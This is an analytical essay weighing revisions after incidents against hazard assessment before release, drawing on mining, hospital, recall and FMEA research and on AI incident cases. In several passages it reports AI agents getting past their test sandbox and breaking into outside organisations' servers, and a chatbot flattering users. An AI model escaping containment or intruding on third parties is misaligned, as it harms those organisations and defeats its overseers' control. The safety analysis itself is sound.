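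The study examined 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), companies applied for fewer patents after an error, tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. They later became less cautious. Polidoro said that no company in the sample excelled at safety and other goals at the same time.

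Patents and trials measure where a company puts its effort rather than safety, and they could change for other reasons. The researchers counted the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to approve a new drug as a serious error, but a company that wants to reverse a refusal may have to run more tests, whatever its attitude to safety. They also counted new boxed warnings on drug labels. Since thorough testing can reveal the need for a warning, a company that searched harder for hazards might record more "errors". The study makes it plausible that attention fades, but it is weaker evidence that fading attention caused the later errors.

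### Rocket launches

Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) found that lessons lasted longer in the space industry. They examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed. They used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected its chance of failing again. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that organisations retained 89% of their knowledge from failures after one year, but only 34% of their knowledge from successes. At that rate, they would retain 56% of their knowledge from failures after five years, by which time the coal mines had lost all the benefit of what they had learned.

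*Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports that researchers found little significant learning from success.

Simply comparing organisations that have failed with those that haven't would be misleading. Almost one launch in ten failed, so organisations with no failures on record are mostly newcomers with unproven rockets. Organisations that failed repeatedly may also have given up, leaving the better ones in the data. Madsen and Desai's model included running totals of successes and failures, which might seem to distinguish between learning from failure and learning from experience in general.

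But *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates that this kind of model can find learning in random numbers. In its simplest form, the model is:

chance of failure = *a* + *b* × (earlier successes) + *c* × (earlier failures)

If *c* is negative, each failure seems to make later failures less likely. Suppose an organisation has three successful launches, then a failure, two more successes and another failure. Among the four launches with no earlier failure, the one that failed came last, after the most successes. The same is true of the three launches with one earlier failure. A failure always comes last in its group because it raises the count of earlier failures for every later launch.

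Among launches with the same number of earlier failures, then, the one that fails always has the most earlier successes. The model therefore gives a positive *b*, as if successes made failure more likely. But the organisation isn't failing more often over time, so *c* must be negative to balance *b*. The result looks like complacency after success and learning after failure, even if the outcomes were random.

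The researchers ran the model on 1,000 sets of random data. It produced statistically significant results about half the time, whereas a sound test would do so only 5% of the time. They list Madsen and Desai's study among those that use a similar model, but caution that extra controls may reduce the problem in any particular study. The 89% figure therefore deserves little weight until someone has estimated it another way, though rocket makers may well learn a great deal from failures.

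### Liver transplants

The same researchers also applied the standard model to 41,704 liver transplants in the United States. Each earlier death within a day of surgery appeared to lower the chance of another by 0.17 percentage points, which looks like learning. But when they replaced the real deaths with random ones, from which nothing could be learned, the apparent reduction was about twice as large, at 0.35 points.

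They then used a simpler test on about 111,600 transplants, asking whether a death made the next operation at the same centre safer. They found no sign of this. The next patient's chance of dying within a day was about 0.8 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 1.1%. The margin of error ranges from almost no increase to more than a doubling. The test adjusts for patients' age and several illnesses, and it allows for each centre's usual death rate, so regression to the mean is much less of a concern. Perhaps the problems that contributed to one death often hadn't been fixed by the next operation.

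However, the test would miss slow improvements. The researchers looked back over at most ten transplants, or about three months, since the average gap between transplants was nearly nine days. If a centre spent a year redesigning its procedures after a death, the benefit would come too late to appear in the results.

### Voluntary and mandated car recalls

A company may respond differently to a failure depending on whether it chooses to act or a regulator forces it to. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, describe arguments in favour of both voluntary and forced action. A company that acts voluntarily may be more committed to the repair and analyse the problem more carefully, whereas one under orders may get defensive and do the minimum. But an order could also jolt a complacent company into searching more deeply for problems.

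A study of all recalls by manufacturers of passenger cars sold in the United States between 1966 and 1999 estimated that voluntary recalls reduced later mandated recalls more than mandated recalls did. The researchers attributed this partly to shallower learning after mandated recalls. The effect differed between manufacturers with a broad range of cars and specialists.

A voluntary recall could reduce mandated recalls without making the company better at building cars. If a company recalls a defective model early, the regulator doesn't need to order a recall, even if the company's next model is just as bad. Companies that recall cars voluntarily may also have been more careful all along. Comparing voluntary and mandated recalls reduces the problem of regression to the mean, because both follow the discovery of a defect, but it removes the problem only if the defects were equally unusual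 for the companies concerned. The line between voluntary and mandated recalls can also be unclear. For example, Tesla recalled Autopilot without a formal order, but only after a federal investigation.

The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety. Roddel's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes a study of 3,117 American car recalls between 1966 and 2013. The researchers found that companies timed recalls to limit the damage to their share price, and that one company's recall prompted a cluster of others. A company with few recalls in a given year might therefore have made good cars, or it might have been waiting for a competitor to issue a recall first.

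### Near misses

In 2002, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. In early 2003, foam broke off Columbia during launch, and the damage led to the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven. NASA suspended shuttle flights, and investigators recommended 29 changes. The hazard was the same on both flights, and Desai attributed the difference in response to people regarding the Atlantis flight as a success and the Columbia flight as a failure.

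A near miss is ambiguous because it shows that a hazard exists but also that the worst didn't happen. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people's reactions depend on which of these they notice. Someone who thinks a disaster nearly happened tends to take more care, while someone who thinks the system coped may feel safer and take more risks. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar ambiguity in June 2026, when they saw agents get past their sandbox without apparent harm and let the test continue.

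Managers can influence how staff interpret such events. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study of anomalies during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. People were more likely to report near misses when NASA put safety above other goals and stressed the project's importance. Near-miss counts are therefore hard to interpret, because a fall may mean that fewer near misses happened or that fewer were reported. Hindsight can also affect which anomalies researchers classify as near misses.

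Coal mines also learned little from minor accidents. After one, a mine's chance of a fatal accident fell by 7% for a year, and then the effect disappeared. But a 7% reduction may still be useful if minor accidents happen often, and it doesn't require anyone to die first.

### What hospitals recommend after an investigation

A hospital's root cause analysis is the closest match to an AI developer's post-mortem. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required one after the most serious events.

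Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 analyses done at a large teaching hospital in New York State between 2001 and 2008. For each, a team of six to eight people typically met once or twice, interviewed those involved and agreed on a report within 30 to 60 days. The teams proposed solutions in only 106 of the analyses. The table lists the four most common types of solution, then three others.

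| Proposed solution | Number | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% |
| Change of process | 98 | 19.6% |
| Reminder of an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% |
| Change of policy | 44 | 8.8% |
| Counselling | 34 | 6.8% |
| Change to the physical environment | 24 | 4.8% |
| Change to computer systems | 23 | 4.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives a total of 731 solutions, but its percentages match the 499 in the main text.)

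Half of the solutions are training, counselling or policies, which mostly depend on people remembering what to do. Another 9% are changes to the physical environment or computer systems, which are more likely to be strong. In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient even though the hospital had a procedure for counting sponges. The team reviewing the case decided the procedure was "effective as written", blamed human error and recommended reminding staff of the policy at two meetings.

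The hospital investigated 25 cases of objects left inside patients during the eight years, along with nine procedures on the wrong part of the body. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that such events recurred because the solutions were weak, which is plausible, but their data can't confirm it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so it left an object inside a patient roughly once in 11,000 operations. Without the rate from earlier years, or from a similar hospital that did not investigate, we can't tell how many cases the analyses prevented, if any. The study also counted the solutions that teams proposed, and the hospital may not have carried them all out.

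Other studies also find that recommendations tend to be weak. *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* cites an Australian study of 227 reports in which few recommendations were of high quality, and a survey in which most Dutch hospital executives responsible for patient safety confirmed that serious events recurred in their hospitals. They thought weak recommendations might be partly to blame. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident*, a review of earlier research, reached a similar conclusion about quality but found no agreed way to judge whether recommendations work. Studies that grade recommendations as strong or weak thus often assume the grading hierarchy is right instead of testing it against later accidents.

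### Whether the investigations work

The most favourable evidence comes from American veterans' hospitals. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, summarises a systematic review of root cause analysis in these hospitals. All ten retrospective studies in the review reported improvements after hospitals carried out the recommendations.

Ten successes out of ten is weaker evidence than it may appear, because hospitals are more likely to write up projects that went well. Regression to the mean is also a serious concern in retrospective studies, because an investigation often follows an unusual run of accidents. A hospital that investigates after five patient falls in a month will probably have fewer the next month anyway. The ten studies also measured success in different ways, and the review called for more use of quantitative patient outcomes.

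Comparing hospitals with each other avoids some of these problems but creates another. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis* page lists a study by Percarpio and Watts (2013) of how the use of root cause analysis related to patient safety at 139 veterans' medical centres. A well-run hospital may investigate more and also harm fewer patients, without one causing the other. The opposite bias can also occur, since a hospital with more accidents has more to investigate.

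Veterans' medical centres completed fewer root cause analyses each year from fiscal 2010 to 2014, according to *VA Root Cause Analysis*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Department of Veterans Affairs had not analysed why, so the decline could mean that patients were safer, that staff reported less or that hospitals had switched to other methods.

Hospitals could test a repair by introducing it at different times, in random order. Those still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and any regression to the mean would affect both groups equally. A single hospital that leaves about three objects inside patients a year would need more than a decade of data both before and after the repair to be reasonably sure of detecting a reduction of half. Forty such hospitals, 20 with the repair and 20 still waiting, could probably detect it within a year.

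## Whether revisions after incidents can replace hazard assessment before release

The AI cases are too few and too different from one another to support the kind of statistics researchers have drawn from mines and hospitals, but a table makes them easier to compare.

| Case | Earliest dated warning | From warning to incident | Time to detection | Main corrective actions | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
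| Uber test car | None with a date, though Uber knew the car would not brake in an emergency | Unknown | Immediate | Automatic braking, second operator | None known before Uber sold the unit |
| Tesla Autopilot | November 2019, report on the Uber crash | Many crashes; recall after 4 years | 2-year investigation | More alerts, suspensions | 20 crashes after the update |
| ChatGPT flattery | None with a date, though staff had discussed the risk | Unknown | 3 days | Rollback, promise of new tests | Alleged |
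| ChatGPT and self-harm | October 2024, suit against Character.AI | About 6 months | Public after 4½ months | Safeguards for long conversations and minors | Alleged |
| Grok's altered instructions | February 2025, unauthorised prompt change | 3 months | 2 days at most | Limits on who can edit prompts | Similar failure in July |
| Grok's edited photographs | December 2025, British plan to ban such tools | Under a month | Days | Paywall, then blocks | Yes, after each change |
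| Waymo and school buses | May 2025, violation in Atlanta | 4 months | About 5 months from that violation | Software fix | Yes |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Late May 2026, agents seen online | 46 days | 9 days | Network barriers, monitoring | Yes, in September |
| Anthropic's breaches | None found | – | 7 months for the earliest | Isolation checks, blocking monitors | None known |

Six of the nine cases have a dated warning. All but Tesla's came between a few weeks and six months before the incident, which is long enough to run a test or postpone a feature. OpenAI and xAI had seen the failure in their own systems, while the other warnings came from outside the companies.

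The cases differ most in how long the harm went unnoticed. A crash or a public post is obvious at once, but a private conversation or a break-in on someone else's server can stay hidden for months. The repairs have a poor record, because similar failures followed in five cases, although Grok's two political failures are only loosely related.

These counts can't show how often warnings come true or repairs fail, because all nine cases ended in an incident. Suppose developers find 100 hazards before release and fix 95 of them. If the other five cause incidents, every recorded case will involve an ignored warning, and the 95 successful fixes won't appear. Warnings that developers ignored without consequence are missing too.

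### The argument for learning after release

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies usually become safer by recovering from harm, not by trying to foresee it. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky call these strategies resilience and anticipation. Anticipation works only if someone knows what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse, and they think this is often impossible. Resilience relies on wealth, knowledge and organisation, which help with problems that nobody predicted.

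They also argue that precautions can cause deaths. They quote an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a middle-aged factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. This may overstate the effect of a pay rise, since healthier people also earn more, but the general point applies to AI. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, every month of delay in deploying them leads to some avoidable injuries.

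OpenAI made a narrower argument in its post-mortem of the flattering update. It favoured extensive testing before launch for known severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks. For subtler problems, such as changes in tone, it expected to learn from real use before its tests caught up. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small changes, and a full hazard assessment of every one would have slowed the releases.

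Real use reveals things that a developer would struggle to predict. For example, OpenAI had noticed far less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. But sycophancy was easier to foresee, since OpenAI's own rules for its models already discouraged it.

Wildavsky's argument is also weakest for hazards like these. He doubted that anyone could know enough to prevent harm, but OpenAI's staff knew in June 2026 that agents were getting past their sandbox. He favoured decentralised trial and error, in which many people try different things and most failures stay small, whereas an update that reaches hundreds of millions of users within two days is a single, very large trial.

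Wildavsky accepted in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

### Who bears the cost of learning

Revisions after a fatal accident can protect others, but they come too late for the people who died. Uber learned to leave automatic braking switched on after its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in the test. The women in Grok's images and the staff of Hugging Face had no say either. When outsiders bear most of the harm, a developer can save money by learning from incidents instead of looking for hazards before release, even if society as a whole loses much more.

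Some of the harm is also permanent. OpenAI could restore an earlier model in a day, but nobody can retrieve every copy of an image that strangers have saved. A developer also can't start learning until someone notices the harm, which took about seven months for Anthropic's first breach.

Even a prompt repair may be too narrow. The National Academies' *Post-Incident Retrospective Process Assessment*, a chapter on chemical accidents, cites the safety engineers Trevor Kletz and Paul Amyotte, who complain that investigators often deal only with the immediate causes, asking why people lost control of a hazard but not why the hazard was there. The chapter also describes air traffic controllers who were given more training after making errors, although investigators had traced the errors to the controllers' software.

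AI developers have made similar choices. OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July 2026 but left it connected to the internet. A year earlier it had promised tests for sycophancy but not for emotional reliance.

### When liability is enough

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful before anything goes wrong. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

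Suppose a precaution costs $600,000 and removes a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A company that expects to pay for all the harm would save $1 million on average, so it takes the precaution. If there is only an even chance that the victims will sue, the average saving falls to $500,000, and the precaution costs more than it saves. The average saving is also $500,000 if the company is certain to be sued but has only $50 million to lose. The harm to the victims is the same in each case.

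For AI developers, the first consideration favours liability, because a developer usually knows its model better than a regulator does and a detailed rule may be out of date within months. Grok's photo feature is one exception, because child protection groups had long experience of similar tools.

A large developer can afford to compensate a bereaved family or a company whose servers its model broke into, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. A small developer might be unable to pay even for much smaller harms.

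The biggest weakness of liability for AI is probably that developers may escape lawsuits. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed, and they could hardly have sued if Anthropic had kept quiet. Some people in Grok's images may never find out about them. Families who sue over a suicide must show that a chatbot caused it, which is difficult when the person was already in distress.

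Court cases are expensive, but they arise only after someone alleges harm, whereas a rule burdens every developer, including the careful ones. This favours short rules that take little effort to follow, such as requiring developers to check that a test environment is cut off from the internet before they start a hacking test.

Liability may therefore be enough when an airline's chatbot misinforms a customer, because the customer knows what happened and the airline can easily repay them. It is much less suitable for hidden intrusions and mass casualties. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), combining liability and regulation generally works better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and companies sometimes escape paying.

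Liability is also a poor argument for skipping hazard assessment. Liability prevents harm only if a company anticipates what it might have to pay for, which requires looking for hazards.

### What hazard analyses catch

Other industries have tested how much these searches find. Chemical engineers often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team imagines deviations in each section of a plant, such as too much pressure or too little flow, and works out their possible causes and consequences. Hospitals often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists how each step of a process could fail and scores the failures.

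*Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) examined 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank to judge which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified. Across all four methods, the share of factors they would have identified was 55%. It was highest for physical equipment, at 66%, and lowest for management and information, at 33%. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the plant's state were especially hard to find.

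The 55% figure may be too high because it rests on judgements about what the methods would have found, made by people who knew what had gone wrong. Studies of real analyses in hospitals are more convincing. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) and *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) studied radiotherapy. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each compared the failures a team had listed with incidents that staff at the same site had reported.

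For *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) collected their reports over a 15-month period after the analysis.

| Study | Relevant reports | Of a type already listed | What the analysis missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 33 | 20 (61%) | Failures of lower severity |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 25 (66%) | Mostly delays and scheduling, also omitted scans |
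| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 13 (59%) | Omitted doses, wrong route prescribed |
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 | 91 (68%) | Duplicate patient records and mislabelled treatment targets, among others |

All four analyses anticipated roughly six or seven reports in ten. (Yang and colleagues themselves give the share missed as 17%, but they divide by all 76 possible failures, including 43 that only the FMEA had listed. Of the failures that staff had reported, it missed 39%.)

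In the first three studies, the incidents happened before the analysis or came from the site's past records, so team members may have remembered some of them. The result from Kornek and colleagues suggests that remembering them made little difference. But their own figure may be too high because staff reported incidents by choosing from buttons that named the failures already on the list.

The share also depends on how broadly a team describes a failure. Gilmore and Rowbottom counted "planner produces undeliverable plan" as one failure, although it has many possible causes. A broad entry matches more incidents, but it gives staff less idea of what to fix.

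Gilmore and Rowbottom's team thought mainly about people doing something wrong and overlooked cases in which nobody did anything. Shebl and colleagues found the same gap. Seven of the nine incidents their teams had missed were omitted doses. AI developers could make a similar mistake by testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice but not whether it fails to get help for someone who needs it.

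A team can also find a serious hazard and rank it too low. FMEA ranks hazards by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's study, treating the wrong patient scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, which put it 31st of 36, while positioning a patient less than 5 mm out of place scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252. Shebl and colleagues object that multiplying these scores makes no mathematical sense, because a severity of 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad.

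### The limits set at the start

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had two groups study the same British service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. One group used a hospital version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and found 72 risks in six hours. The other used a quicker method based on "what if" questions and found 61 in two hours. Each group found less than half of the other's risks.

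This overlap gives a rough idea of how many risks both groups missed. The first group found about 37% of the risks on the second group's list. If it found the same share of all risks, the 72 risks it found would imply a total of about 195. Using a slightly more careful formula, the researchers estimated a total of 190, of which the two groups together had found about 110. The true total could well be higher, because both groups were likely to notice the most obvious risks.

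Both groups missed the most serious known problem. Earlier root cause analyses and interviews had shown that the greatest danger arose when patients moved between the service and other parts of the health system, such as their family doctors. But both groups worked from a diagram of the tasks that the service controlled. In its April 2026 security drive, Anthropic similarly overlooked tests run by outside firms.

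Chemical companies' searches for hazards have also been incomplete. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) uses accidents investigated by the US Chemical Safety Board to show how companies misapplied hazard analysis methods and left hazards undetected or underestimated. According to MacGregor's *Results Matter*, the most frequent fault in the 21 accidents was failing to identify credible causes. However, MacGregor promotes a rival to HAZOP, and analyses that preceded accidents are a biased sample because the board doesn't investigate when an analysis prevents an accident.

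These studies suggest that assessment before release is not enough on its own, but that it finds many potential failures, often with little staff time. Gilmore and Rowbottom's analysis took about 30 hours of staff time for a service that treated 750 patients in two years. Yang's team listed 63 failures, 43 of which had not appeared in two and a half years of incident reports. Some of those 43 may never happen, but a hospital that waited for incidents would not have known about any of them.

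None of this research involves AI. An assessment of a language model might catch fewer hazards, because a model has no parts list or fixed sequence of steps for a team to work through. But a developer can test a model in millions of simulated conversations without endangering anyone, which a hospital can't do with its patients.

### A hypothetical update

Some invented numbers show how much a test before release could be worth. The expected harm before a developer repairs a fault is:

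harm = rate × exposure × delay

Suppose an update causes one harmful conversation per million users a day, 500 million people use it, and the developer takes four days to notice and withdraw it. The expected total is 1 × 500 × 4 = 2,000 harmful conversations.

If a low-effort test before release had a 60% chance of catching the fault, the expected number of harmful conversations would fall to 800. Halving the delay to two days instead would reduce it to 1,000. The test prevents much more harm when the harm is hard to notice. With a delay of 120 days, 60,000 harmful conversations are expected without the test, and the test would prevent 36,000 of them on average.

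A test before release makes no difference if it can't detect the fault or if the developer releases the update anyway. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's A/B test couldn't detect flattery.

Ordinary sampling would also miss a fault this rare. If each user has one conversation a day, 10,000 typical conversations have only a 1% chance of including a harmful one. The developer would need about three million for a 95% chance. If the fault appears once in 1,000 conversations with simulated users in distress, a targeted test would need only about 3,000 of those conversations for the same chance. But the developer would first have to identify distress as a condition to test, which is the purpose of a hazard assessment.

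Holding back an update for testing can also do more harm than the test prevents. Suppose only one update in 20 has such a fault, so that with a four-day delay the test prevents an average of 60 harmful conversations per update. If the update would also prevent one harmful conversation per ten million users a day, holding it back allows 50 harmful conversations a day. A one-day test is then just worthwhile, but a two-day test is not, because it allows 100.

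A gradual release falls between testing beforehand and repairing afterwards. If only 1% of users get the update at first, the expected number of harmful conversations over four days falls from 2,000 to 20. Even if the fault takes ten times as long to notice among so few people, the total is 200. Gradual release works well for frequent, minor harms but badly for an agent that could attack a third party, because a single copy might be enough to carry out the attack.

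The formula counts every harm equally and assumes that the repair works. If the fault comes back, the developer has to add the harm from the next delay. The result also depends on the inputs, just as the FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX depended on its assumption about pilots.

### The objection from hindsight

Developers can object that all this seems easy only because everyone now knows which hazards mattered. The National Academies suggest checking for this hindsight bias by looking at whether people running similar facilities had anticipated the same chain of events before the accident. If they hadn't, investigators should suspect hindsight bias, but there is less reason to worry if they had.

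Several AI cases pass this check, because the people who gave warnings before Tesla's recall, Adam Raine's death and the release of Grok's photo feature could not have known what would happen.

Critics of Anthropic have a weaker case, because no dated warning has come to light and other developers using the same supplier reportedly had breaches too. Their argument that Anthropic should have known depends on how basic the missing check was, and hindsight can affect that judgement.

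Dated warnings also don't show how many similar warnings were followed by no incident. The right response to a weak warning is often just to look more closely, since a developer that stopped work after every odd alert would get little done. A closer look may take little time. Trying to open a website from inside a sandbox, for example, takes a few seconds. Once OpenAI's staff had investigated the alert of 27 June 2026, it was no longer a weak warning.

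The National Academies also warn of the opposite bias, in which people who assess a system beforehand tend to assume that its safety features will work and that everyone will follow the emergency procedures. OpenAI assumed in its safety case for its September training run that the model could not reach the internet. Assessments like this can understate a hazard, and an incident can correct them.

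### Using incidents to improve the next assessment

Safety engineers usually recommend both assessing hazards before release and making revisions after incidents, so that each incident improves the next search for hazards. Kornek and colleagues tested this approach in a German radiotherapy department. They started with 23 possible failures from an earlier failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and asked staff to report anything that went wrong, however minor. A safety officer then worked backwards from each unfamiliar report to the failures that could have caused it.

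The department added 16 failures to its list in 15 months. Of the 304 reports, only six described adverse events and 32 described near misses. The rest described inconveniences, such as repeated scans, so staff learned a lot without waiting for serious harm.

On average, the new failures had about the same risk scores as the original 23. This seems to conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues that the failures an FMEA missed were less severe. One explanation is that Kornek's team scored each failure by its worst potential outcome, even if the reported incident was trivial. The sample of 39 failures may also have been too small to reveal a real difference.

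The reports were much less useful for estimating how often failures happen. Staff had enough evidence to raise the estimated frequency of one of the original 23 failures and could not disprove the other 22 estimates. Twelve of the 23 failures never appeared in a report. If the department had started with an empty list and relied on reports, it would still not have known about those twelve after 15 months.

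This method therefore needs an initial assessment, and it works only if an incident can change what that assessment covers. Anthropic's new tests, which imitate the breaches of 2026, should help it catch another model that behaves the same way. To find a different kind of failure, Anthropic would need to ask what else its earlier assessments had left out.

Kornek and colleagues did not measure whether patients became safer. A longer list of hazards helps only if someone acts on it.
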